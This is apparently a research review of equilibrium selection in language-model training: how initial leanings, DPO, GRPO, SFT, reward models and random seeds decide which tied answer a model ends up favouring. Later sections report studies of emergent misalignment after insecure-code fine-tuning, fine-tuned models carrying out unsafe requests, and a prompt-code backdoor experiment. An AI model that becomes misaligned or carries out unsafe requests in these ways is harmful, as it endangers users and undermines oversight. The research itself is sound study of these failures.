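The paper tracks entropy but not which answer is more probable. A direct calculation with its update rule shows that the starting point eventually stops mattering. If the steps are small, p moves between 0 and 1 and in the long run spends equal time in intervals of equal length. One answer therefore has more than 90% of the probability about 20% of the time, and it is equally likely to be either answer.

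This result depends on the update in Chen and colleagues' theory dividing each advantage by the answer's current probability. A rare answer's probability therefore changes a lot whenever the policy samples that answer. Softmax policy gradient doesn't do this division, so a lopsided policy can stay lopsided for much longer.

Majority-vote rewards give the starting point a more lasting effect. Some developers train models on problems without known answers by sampling several answers and rewarding those that agree with the majority. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyzes this method for two answers and three samples. The average push on the log-odds of an answer with probability p is

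p · (1 − p) · (2p − 1)

Training pushes the policy toward whichever answer it already gives more often, and the push is zero at an even split. Unlike the tied preference game, this is a coordination problem, because an answer earns more when the policy gives it more often. The even split separates the two answers' basins of attraction. With small steps, an answer that starts at 55% reaches 90% after a training time of about 28. The same change took about 8,900 in the earlier softmax example, where the lead came only from a disappearing third answer.

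Chance can still overturn a small lead. A rough calculation from Ding's formulas suggests that at a learning rate of 0.125, an answer that starts at 55% wins about three quarters of runs. At a tenth of that rate, it wins about 99% of them.

Ding's simulations add an interaction between problems by having all the two-answer problems in a run share one parameter, which can push them all towards the same answer. In the main setup, half the problems start with a 62% preference for one answer and half with a 62% preference for the other. When there are few problems, each moves towards the answer that started at 62%, but above around 536 problems, they all end on the same answer.

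The starting preferences were exactly balanced, so only sampling noise could break the symmetry. At 584 problems, close to the critical size, some runs with identical settings ended on a single answer and others did not. Noise in roughly the first 100 passes through the data determined the outcome. When every problem started with a preference stronger than about 79%, no run ended on a single answer, even with many more problems and ten times as much training.

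### What the tables leave out

In nearly all of these simulations, each response or action has its own adjustable probability, so a response that the policy never samples can gain probability only when others lose it. In a neural network, responses share weights, so reinforcing one soup recipe can also raise the probability of a similar recipe that the model has never sampled. The sampling threshold therefore can't apply to each exact wording separately. To address this, Lochab and colleagues' theory treats all solutions that use the same strategy as one response, but a real network has no fixed boundaries between strategies.

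The shared parameter in Ding's simulations connects problems in one simple way. To test this approximation, Ding trained small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, with majority-vote rewards. Each input was a list of six digits, and the network had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding measured how strongly the problems influenced each other before training and used a simplified model to predict which settings would make the network collapse onto one answer.

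The predictions ranked the settings by risk fairly well. They agreed with the more common outcome in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have done at least as well. In one network, almost no problem started in the range where the simplified model predicts instability, but 17 of 42 runs still collapsed.

Ding traces some of the errors to changes in how strongly problems influence each other during training. But those changes were small in the networks that collapsed despite confident starts, and do not explain why they collapsed. When Ding built the network so that no parameter could push every problem towards the same answer, no runs collapsed, even from very uncertain starts.

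## Language-model experiments that vary the starting point or the method

All prompts in a language model share the same weights, so results from small simulations may not carry over. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* provides the most direct test of whether the starting point and the algorithm still determine which of several tied answers a model favors. Its experiments give models different leanings, then train them further with different methods on data that ranges from one-sided to evenly split.

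### Eleven starting points

The researchers kept 200 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, on which Democrats and Republicans most often choose answers on opposite sides of the scale. A similar set for education had 156 questions, and one for religion had 104. The researchers used half of each set for training, with 25 rewordings of each question, and the other half to test whether leanings spread to new questions. They varied the share of training examples favoring the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

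The experiments used three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Base models can predict text but have not yet learned to follow instructions. All five training sequences began with SFT, which taught the model to answer with an option number. One sequence ended there, and the other four continued with DPO, GRPO, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO.

An agreement score measures which of two groups a model's answers match more often. It is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the first group's majority answer, out of those on which it matches either group's. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match each group equally often.

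To vary the starting point, the researchers trained eleven copies of Llama with SFT, one on each party mixture. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then put each copy through all five sequences, trying all eleven mixtures in the final stage. "SFT alone" here meant a second round of SFT.

The second round of SFT erased the initial leaning. All eleven copies crossed 0.5 when the final mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to its initial leaning, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some copies never reached balance in sequences that included GRPO, whatever the final mixture. The table shows how many of each model's eleven starting copies never reached balance.

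| Sequence | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The three-stage sequences were a harder test because the researchers used the starting mixture in every stage before the last. A copy that leaned Democratic after SFT was trained on Democratic data again before the final stage, which was meant to reverse the lean. The higher failure counts therefore don't show that combining DPO with GRPO is worse in itself. The order of the two methods hardly mattered for Llama and had opposite effects for Qwen and OLMo.

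### Why the methods differ

The idealized targets described earlier explain the results of SFT and DPO on balanced data. The target for SFT is the mixture, whatever the starting policy, while the target for balanced DPO has the same odds as the starting policy.

On other mixtures, the DPO target depends on both the start and the data. Suppose one of two answers wins a share p of the pairs, and let s be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of that answer above their value in the reference policy. DPO minimizes

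−p · log σ(βs) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βs)

which is smallest when σ(βs) = p. Solving for s gives

final odds = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The experiment used β = 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. By this formula, a model that starts at 99 to 1 needs about 61% opposing labels to reach an even split, and one that starts at 10,000 to 1 needs about 72%. This matches the pattern in the experiment, where models with stronger leanings needed larger opposing majorities.

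The formula can't explain why some copies stayed unbalanced at every mixture after a final stage of DPO. If all the labels favor the opposing answer, the best policy always gives that answer, regardless of the starting point, so training must have stopped well short of the optimum in those cases.

GRPO fails for another reason, since this experiment used no KL penalty to pull the model towards its starting policy. GRPO makes no update when all the answers sampled for a prompt agree, and the experiment sampled only eight per prompt. At the sampling temperature used, which exaggerates the leading answer, a model that favors one of two answers by 99 to 1 gives eight identical samples about 99% of the time, and one that favors it by 80 to 20 does so about 36% of the time. A model that strongly favors one answer therefore gives GRPO few chances to reinforce the other.

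This also explains why GRPO did better directly after SFT than after SFT and DPO. At its optimum, SFT on a 90 to 10 mixture gives odds of 9 to 1, which leaves some disagreement among the samples. A further round of DPO on the same mixture would, at its optimum, multiply those odds by about 3.5 billion. Real training stops far short of that, but it still moves the model towards near-certainty before GRPO begins.

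SFT also used a learning rate of 0.0002, 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. The targets above imply that the starting point should affect the result of balanced DPO but not that of SFT. However, part of the gap could be due to SFT moving the model further. Running SFT at the lower rate, or DPO at the higher one, would help to separate these explanations.

### Amplifying unbalanced data

The researchers also measured how much models exaggerate an imbalance in new data, rather than retain an old leaning. They used balanced data in every stage but the last, so most models entered that stage with little leaning. They then compared each model's final agreement score with the share of Democratic answers in the last stage's data. For example, if 70% of those answers are Democratic and the model agrees with Democrats on 85% of questions, the amplification is 15 points.

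On the party questions covered in training, Llama's average amplification was 13.8 points after SFT, 17.9 after SFT then DPO, and 11.4 after SFT then GRPO. Applying DPO after GRPO gave 17.3, but the reverse order gave only 0.2. The largest possible average is 25 points, and a model that stayed at 0.5 for every mixture would score −25.

Running GRPO after DPO therefore amplified the imbalance in the new data least, although in the earlier test its result depended most on the model's starting leaning. GRPO gets a weaker signal from a confident model, which could explain both results. SFT does the opposite, erasing old leanings and amplifying new imbalances.

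The SFT result partly reflects the agreement score, which counts only a policy's most likely answer. A policy that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question scores 1, because its most likely answer is always Democratic. When the researchers repeated the analysis with full probabilities, amplification fell for every sequence, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. DPO amplifies the probabilities directly, since by the formula above a 60% majority multiplies the odds by 58.

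When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, agreement varied almost linearly with the mixture. On questions the training data did not cover, the models' leanings shifted in the same direction as the mixture, but by less, and the shift leveled off below 30% and above 70%.

### Balance across questions and within them

An agreement score of 0.5 can describe different policies. A model might split its probability evenly on every question, or always side with Democrats on half of the questions and with Republicans on the rest. If the population is evenly divided on each question, both policies are equilibria, but under the second, the same people lose out every time anyone asks a given question.

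The researchers also measured confidence, which is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over all options and 1 when it puts everything on one. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 means a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.9 means about 99 to 1. When every stage used balanced data, average confidence was below 0.25 for SFT, roughly 0.5 for SFT then GRPO, and about 0.7 for SFT then DPO. With three stages, it was nearly 0.8 when DPO came last and over 0.9 when GRPO came last. All of these sequences usually ended near balance overall, but those with DPO collapsed much further on individual questions.

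The base model also affected how spread out the trained policy was. After SFT then GRPO on the same balanced data, confidence was about 0.26 for Qwen and 0.37 for Llama, but OLMo's policy collapsed, with confidence close to 1.

The collapse could have come from small majorities in the data rather than from the algorithm breaking an exact tie. Each question had 25 rewordings, an odd number, so its labels couldn't split evenly. The data could be balanced overall while every question had a majority of at least 13 to 12. For a question with a 13 to 12 majority, the DPO formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.2, whereas the SFT target is a 52 to 48 split.

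Models that reach the same leaning by different routes can also differ in how easily that leaning can be reversed. The researchers scaled down the last stage's change to the weights. In two-stage sequences, this switched 59% of the relevant answers to the other group's choice when the model had leaned Republican before the last stage and Democratic after it, but only 1% when it had leaned Democratic throughout. The final agreement score therefore does not fully predict what a later stage of training will do.

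### Crossing base models with training data

The starting copies in the party experiment got their leanings from data on the same questions, but a leaning can also come from data that never mentions the subject. The same paper trained small models on answers that opinionated Llama models, the teachers, gave to 5,000 questions testing common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic. In every comparison, models whose teachers had opposite leanings moved apart in the directions of their teachers' leanings.

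In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied how much of a model's behavior comes from its base model. They fine-tuned the base models OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B separately on two instruction datasets, Flan (a large collection of language tasks) and Tulu-2 (a set of conversations). They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave twelve models.

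They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they compared how much a model allocated to some purpose with and without a preceding question that mentioned 74%. They then measured whether models resembled each other more when they shared a base model or a dataset.

The silhouette score is 1 for perfectly separated groups and 0 for no separation. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random grouping. Models with different base models were on average about 12% further apart than models with the same one. In a similar comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral models, the differences again tracked the base model more closely than the dataset.

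The base model therefore had more influence than the dataset, but a score of 0.104 is still low, and most of the differences between models did not come from which base they shared. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the experiment can't identify which of these made the difference. Cognitive biases are a useful comparison, even though they are not tied answers, because neither instruction dataset aimed to teach them.

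Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that fine-tuning data had more influence. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models with SFT on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another language model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

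Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each shift matched the most common stance in the dataset's relevant examples, of which 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

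These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues if fine-tuning mainly changes the behavior its examples demonstrate. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers to questions on political topics, whereas Flan and Tulu-2 were not designed to show how to respond to an anchoring number. In the party experiment, the smaller shifts on questions that the fine-tuning examples did not cover also fit this explanation.

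Bhatia and colleagues then trained the resulting models on two popular preference datasets. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in style or length, so the data was nearly tied on stance. The models mostly kept the stances they had learned in SFT. On one of the datasets, DPO changed the probability of each stance by at most 0.13 on three topics. The paper describes the changes as minimal, although SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy, raised support on climate change by 0.27.

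To test what happens without a tie, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. In one version of the data they always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and in the other they always marked the opposing answer. On immigration, with the supporting answers preferred, the small Llama model's support changed by 0.53 under DPO, 0.15 under SimPO and 0.00 under PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older relative of GRPO, and here it used a separate reward model and a KL penalty. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

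Incomplete training or imperfect transfer to the test questions is a better explanation for the partial shift than the one the researchers give, DPO's reference policy. These labels were unanimous, so the best DPO policy on the training prompts would always take the preferred stance, whatever the reference.

This may also explain why Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO moved less from the reference with a smaller β, although the formula above allows it to move further. Early in training, the size of a DPO gradient is proportional to β, so a smaller β can mean less movement in a short run, even though the eventual target is further away. Optimizers that rescale gradients would weaken this effect.

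### Choosing between solution formats

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) controlled the starting point unusually well because they pretrained their models from scratch. The pretraining text included up to three sets of math problems, each with solutions in a recognizable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format.

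Two correct solutions in different formats therefore tie, but the formats as a whole do not, because a model is usually more accurate in one than in another. The experiment shows how training selects among several ways to succeed, but the winning format may win simply because it is more reliable.

A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the problems. This switch came with the largest gain in accuracy. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training, which suggests some of the lost variety had been useful.

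PPO did not always select the most common format or the most accurate one. When the pretraining mixture included OpenMathInstruct1 four times, the pretrained model used that dataset's format for 62% of solutions and TinyGSM's for 28%, but PPO led to TinyGSM's format. When the mixture included it eight times, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but PPO led to OpenMathInstruct1's format and overall accuracy fell.

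GRPO led to the same winning format as PPO in both cases, so the reversal is less likely to be due to chance alone. Evidently, the starting model matters in ways that the formats' starting shares don't capture. Extra pretraining may have changed how easily the model could improve in each format, or how strongly learning on one problem carried over to others.

Model size also affected which format training selected. With the same three datasets, a 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, even though this was its least common format at the start and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. The larger model may have had more room to improve in ordinary language.

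With PPO, a KL penalty of 0.01 kept some ordinary-language solutions in the small model, while penalties of 0 and 0.001 led to near-complete collapse. With GRPO, raising the penalty to 0.01 did not prevent collapse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their PPO code subtracts the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code adds it to the training loss separately.

They also tried expert iteration, which samples many solutions from the model and trains on the correct ones with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model shifted only slightly towards one format. Each round restarted from the original base model, so early shifts towards a format had less chance to compound.

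### The reward model's starting point

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too. If two answers tie among raters, that model's earlier training may lead it to score one higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) investigates this in reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers used the reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then used word lists from psychology to compare the values expressed by high-scoring and low-scoring words.

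Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma. The researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the underlying language models assign, first in the instruction-tuned versions and then in the pretrained ones. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the two bases and controlled the source and amount of preference data.

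This gives base models a second way to influence the outcome, since the policy and the reward model each start from one. Even a small error in the reward model can matter at a tie. By the earlier formula for reward training with a KL penalty, if the reward model scores one tied answer 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the odds of that answer over the other end up about 7.4 times what they were in the reference policy. Every run that uses the same reward model favors that answer in this way, so averaging over the policy's random seeds won't remove the effect.

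### Random rewards

Random rewards, like those in the two-answer simulations, create the most extreme tie because every policy gets the same reward on average. Any lasting change in behavior must then come from the starting model, the algorithm or chance.

Chen and colleagues, who ran those simulations, also tried random rewards on language models. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, and tested it on 500 competition problems. They compared repeated runs with and without clipping. With clipping here, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value no longer improves the training objective.

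Entropy fell in the runs with clipping and rose in those without it, so clipping affected which of the equally rewarded policies the model reached. It did so even though it applied to no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. As in the simulations, the entropy results do not show which answers became more likely.

Accuracy sometimes improves under random rewards, even though they contain no information about which answers are correct, and researchers disagree about why. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier paper by Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can rise in one update. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Clipping might therefore favor answers that the model already considers likely, which for a strong model are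 often correct. Others suspected that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. Oertell and colleagues did not find consistent gains and blamed flaws in the evaluation.

Chen and colleagues' comparison is evidence against the clipping explanation. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. A Llama-based reasoning model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, but training became unstable around step 150 and accuracy dropped sharply. This model also improved with clipping, which suggests the gains are not specific to Qwen.

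They also calculate that, with typical settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than the experiment because, under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its size measures noise. The correction, though much smaller, could still have a larger effect over hundreds of updates if it always pushed in the same direction.

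Their explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. Suppose the model samples G answers to a problem and c of them are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined advantage of c(G − c)/G. On average, random rewards reduce this advantage by the same amount, which shrinks as the model gets more problems right.

But the average reduction equals the entire original advantage, so the remaining signal averages zero for both strong and weak models. The noise also shrinks as c approaches G, which can help explain why strong models have steadier accuracy curves, but not why their accuracy rises. The experiments make clipping an unlikely cause of the gains, but they don't identify the actual cause.

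### Evidence on learning rate

None of these experiments varies only the learning rate and records which of several equally good behaviors wins. Zhao and colleagues tried four rates between 0.000005 and 0.001, but only for expert iteration, and they report how the rate affected accuracy, not which format won. Before comparing biases, Itzhak and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings to check that their models performed well on a general-knowledge test. In the party experiment, the learning rate changed together with the method.

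A proper test would start from one model, use tied data and try several learning rates with several seeds each, keeping the learning rate times the number of updates constant. Otherwise, a model trained at a low rate might stay near its starting point only because it had moved less overall. The earlier calculations for simple models predict that, with this product fixed, a higher rate should spread the end points of different runs further apart and larger batches should bring them closer together.

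## Fine-tuning runs that differ only in the random seed

Researchers can measure the effect of chance by training one model several times on the same data with different random seeds. Many of the studies below use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The seed then sets the initial values of these matrices and the order of the data. In GRPO, it also affects which responses the model samples, and therefore which ones training can reinforce.

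Two runs can differ without having reached different equilibria. Four signs together would make a good case that they have:

- The runs score equally well on the training objective. Otherwise one of them may simply have learned less.
- When raters compare the two models' responses, each model wins about half the time, because any two equilibria tie.
- The models reliably behave differently, giving different mixes of answers when they receive the same prompts many times.
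- The difference is larger than evaluation noise, which researchers can estimate by testing a single model repeatedly.

Estimating a head-to-head win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. A tie between two policies doesn't prove that they are equilibria, since a third policy might beat both. In the earlier 20-token experiment, the runs that split 3, 1, 1 show all four signs, because every correct token earns the same reward. None of the language-model studies below reports a head-to-head comparison between seeds.

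### Opinions, biases and safety

The most relevant seed test is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, because its training data ranges from one-sided to evenly split. The researchers ran all five training sequences on the party questions with three seeds. They calculated the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds at each of the eleven mixtures. The table gives the root mean square of these standard deviations, a kind of average that gives large values more weight.

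| Sequence | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

According to the paper's text, DPO varied least on all three models. The table supports this for Llama and OLMo, but Qwen varied least with GRPO followed by DPO. The claim holds for Qwen only without that sequence, which the paper also leaves out when discussing GRPO.

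GRPO after SFT varied more across seeds than SFT alone on Qwen and OLMo, but less on Llama. A proposed explanation for the larger spread is that sampling responses during training adds another source of randomness. Running DPO before GRPO roughly halved the spread on Qwen and OLMo, perhaps because a confident model samples fewer different answers.

All of these spreads are small compared with the effect of the training data, which moved agreement with Democrats from almost 0 to almost 1. But an agreement score can stay stable even when many individual answers change. Each score covers about 100 questions, so if the seed settled every question by an independent coin flip, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Most of the values in the table are therefore compatible with seeds changing many answers. The values above 0.05 suggest that a seed can also shift many answers toward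 the same party, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

Itzhak and colleagues also trained with three seeds. Scores for the 32 cognitive biases varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Some biases hardly changed, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Across biases, the average scores from the three seeds correlated with those of the original developers' fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers conclude that chance mainly affects how strongly a bias shows. However, the correlations are moderate, and differences in the training setup could also have lowered them.

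In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how often fine-tuned models carry out unsafe requests. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on each of two sets of ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination. The data contained no safety-related questions, so the training objective did little to determine how the models would respond to unsafe requests.

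A model's harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe instructions it carried out. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four epochs on one dataset scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

The researchers also tested a single model five times to measure evaluation noise, and its score changed from test to test. When they removed this noise by having each model always give its most likely answer, the scores still differed between seeds, so chance in training did affect the scores. The effect was probably smaller than the range of 0.09, because that range was the largest of many and because five tests of one model would typically span about 0.05 if the 440 outcomes were independent draws.

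### Similar accuracy, different answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on 13 standard tasks with five seeds each. They measured accuracy and consistency, the share of test items on which two runs give the same answer.

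On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy varied by 2.8 points and two runs gave different answers to 21% of the items.

The paper's example of this effect contains an error. It reports an average accuracy of 90.34% on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, but also reports that two runs were both correct on only 52.33% of items. If each run is wrong on fewer than 10% of items, both must be correct on more than 80%.

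Some runs probably failed to train on the tasks with the largest spreads. On one version of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Another version averaged 84%. Two or three runs that did no better than guessing would produce the 69.6% average.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar pattern in a much larger model. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a mixture of mathematics, commonsense and logic questions. This variation was about twice the sampling error for a test of that size. The 7.7-point range was also larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

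The researchers describe the low score as an occasional failure, not ordinary scatter. If all three scores came from a single bell curve, two of them would be this close together, relative to the full range, only about 4% of the time. But they noticed the pattern after seeing the scores, and three runs are too few to estimate the usual variation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

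The low-scoring run did behave differently. It left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. In one configuration, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements the model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. These differences in behavior are reliable, but they aren't evidence of two equally good policies, because one run is plainly worse.

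Other behavior was stable. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and each run's typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. The reasoning examples in the training data were consistently in Greek, so no other language was tied with it.

### Runs that split into distinct groups

Models with nearly equal test scores can have learned different solutions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some runs always concluded that the second sentence followed from the first.

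McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training loss has many local minima that training could equally well reach. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of runs that used syntax and another that relied on which words the sentences shared. It cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the training loss. If so, the weaker runs had not just stopped early on the way to the better solution.

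The general term for this problem is underspecification. A task is underspecified if models can do equally well on data like the training data while behaving differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour and colleagues, tested for this by changing arbitrary choices such as the random seed and then giving the models unusual inputs. The paper found underspecification in every application it examined.

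A tied preference game is a special case in which raters like the alternatives equally well. The two groups of BERT runs performed equally well only on ordinary sentences, and anyone who cared about distinguishing subject from object would prefer the runs that used syntax.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* comes closer to a true tie, because two rules fit its training data, one based on counting and one on hierarchical structure. Transformers learned different rules depending on the seed and the training settings, whereas LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the hierarchical one. The architecture can therefore determine whether the random seed affects which rule a network learns.

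*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* fine-tuned a model to act as whichever US president's number appeared in a random-looking code in the prompt. The model also responded correctly to the numbers of presidents who were not in the training data, but only with some seeds. In those runs, accuracy on these presidents rose from chance to perfect without any matching change in training loss.

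*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest statistical evidence of a split. The researchers took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture.

With 10% MMLU questions, the runs formed two clusters. One had almost zero accuracy because the models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The models' losses on the questions also formed two clusters, so the split wasn't an artifact of counting answers as right or wrong. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster at p < 0.001. With 5% MMLU questions most runs failed, and with more than 20% all of them succeeded. A model three times as large succeeded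 in every run at 10%.

Chance therefore mattered most when there was barely enough data for the model to learn the task. But the runs either succeeded or failed, rather than reaching equally good alternatives, and replacing whole layers disturbs a model more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

The pretraining seed can matter more than the fine-tuning seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about geometric relations between cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

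On questions that combined cities from both groups, the best accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%, although all the pretraining losses were within a 5% band. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different data orders each. The data order made little difference except for models on the boundary between success and failure.

To find the cause, they trained two weak models to match the internal representations of a strong one, which raised the weak models' accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the strong model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. Two starting models can therefore give nearly the same probabilities to every response and still respond differently to further training. The theory of equilibrium selection doesn't cover this difference because it describes a starting model only by its policy.

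### Reward models and preference optimization

Training the reward model also involves a random seed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Each scored 16 responses to the same prompt and selected the best one. Two reward models pretrained with different seeds selected different responses more than half the time.

Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses exaggerates small differences in scores, because several responses may be nearly tied. But these differences carried over into training, and the resulting policy was highly tuned to the particular reward model. Experiments that change only the policy's seed leave out the chance variation that comes from the reward model.

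Most seed tests of preference optimization measure performance. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three seeds and measured how often its responses beat those of a fixed comparison model. The win rate was 33.8% for SimPO (standard deviation 1.4 points) and 38.2% for a newer method (standard deviation 0.5 points). *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used five seeds and found that DPO's improvement over SFT was much larger than its variation between seeds.

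These tests show that a method works reliably, but they don't show that different runs produce policies that behave alike. Two policies that each beat a common opponent 34% of the time may give different answers, and one may beat the other.

*CaveBench* (2026) shows that an overall score can hide differences between runs. In its test, a model reconstructs sequences of up to six events. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall, but 57% and 55% on four-event sequences. The gap on four-event sequences was larger for two runs of KTO, which trains a model on individual answers labeled good or bad. Those runs scored 35% and 41.5%, though both scored 14.5% on six-event sequences.

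With only 200 four-event questions, the standard error of a difference between two independent scores would be about 5 points. The KTO gap of 6.5 points could therefore disappear on new questions. Both runs answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question would be a more sensitive test.

### Other explanations for differences between seeds

Differences between runs have at least three possible explanations other than a choice between equally good policies. Training may have stopped before the runs reached the same end point. The evaluation may be too noisy to compare them. Or the runs may have reached different solutions, one of which is better.

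If training stops too early, two runs that would reach the same outcome at different times can appear to reach different outcomes. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three showed a statistically significant effect with only one.

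In all three of those models, the other seed produced a non-significant change in the same direction. This is weak evidence of two distinct outcomes, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

The researchers also tested the models during training. One large Qwen model was still aligned at step 24 with one seed, but stayed aligned only until step 12 with the other. Both runs were misaligned by the end, but comparing them at step 20 would have suggested that the two seeds led to different outcomes.

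*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found a similar effect on a general-knowledge test. The standard deviation of scores across three seeds was 3.6 points after 20 steps of fine-tuning and 0.4 points after 160 steps.

More training doesn't always remove the differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models at many points during pretraining. The models first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, and then all but the smaller ones slowly came together again. Larger models did so faster. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that models can acquire an ability suddenly, at a time that depends partly on chance. Two runs may therefore look permanently different shortly before the slower one acquires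 the ability.

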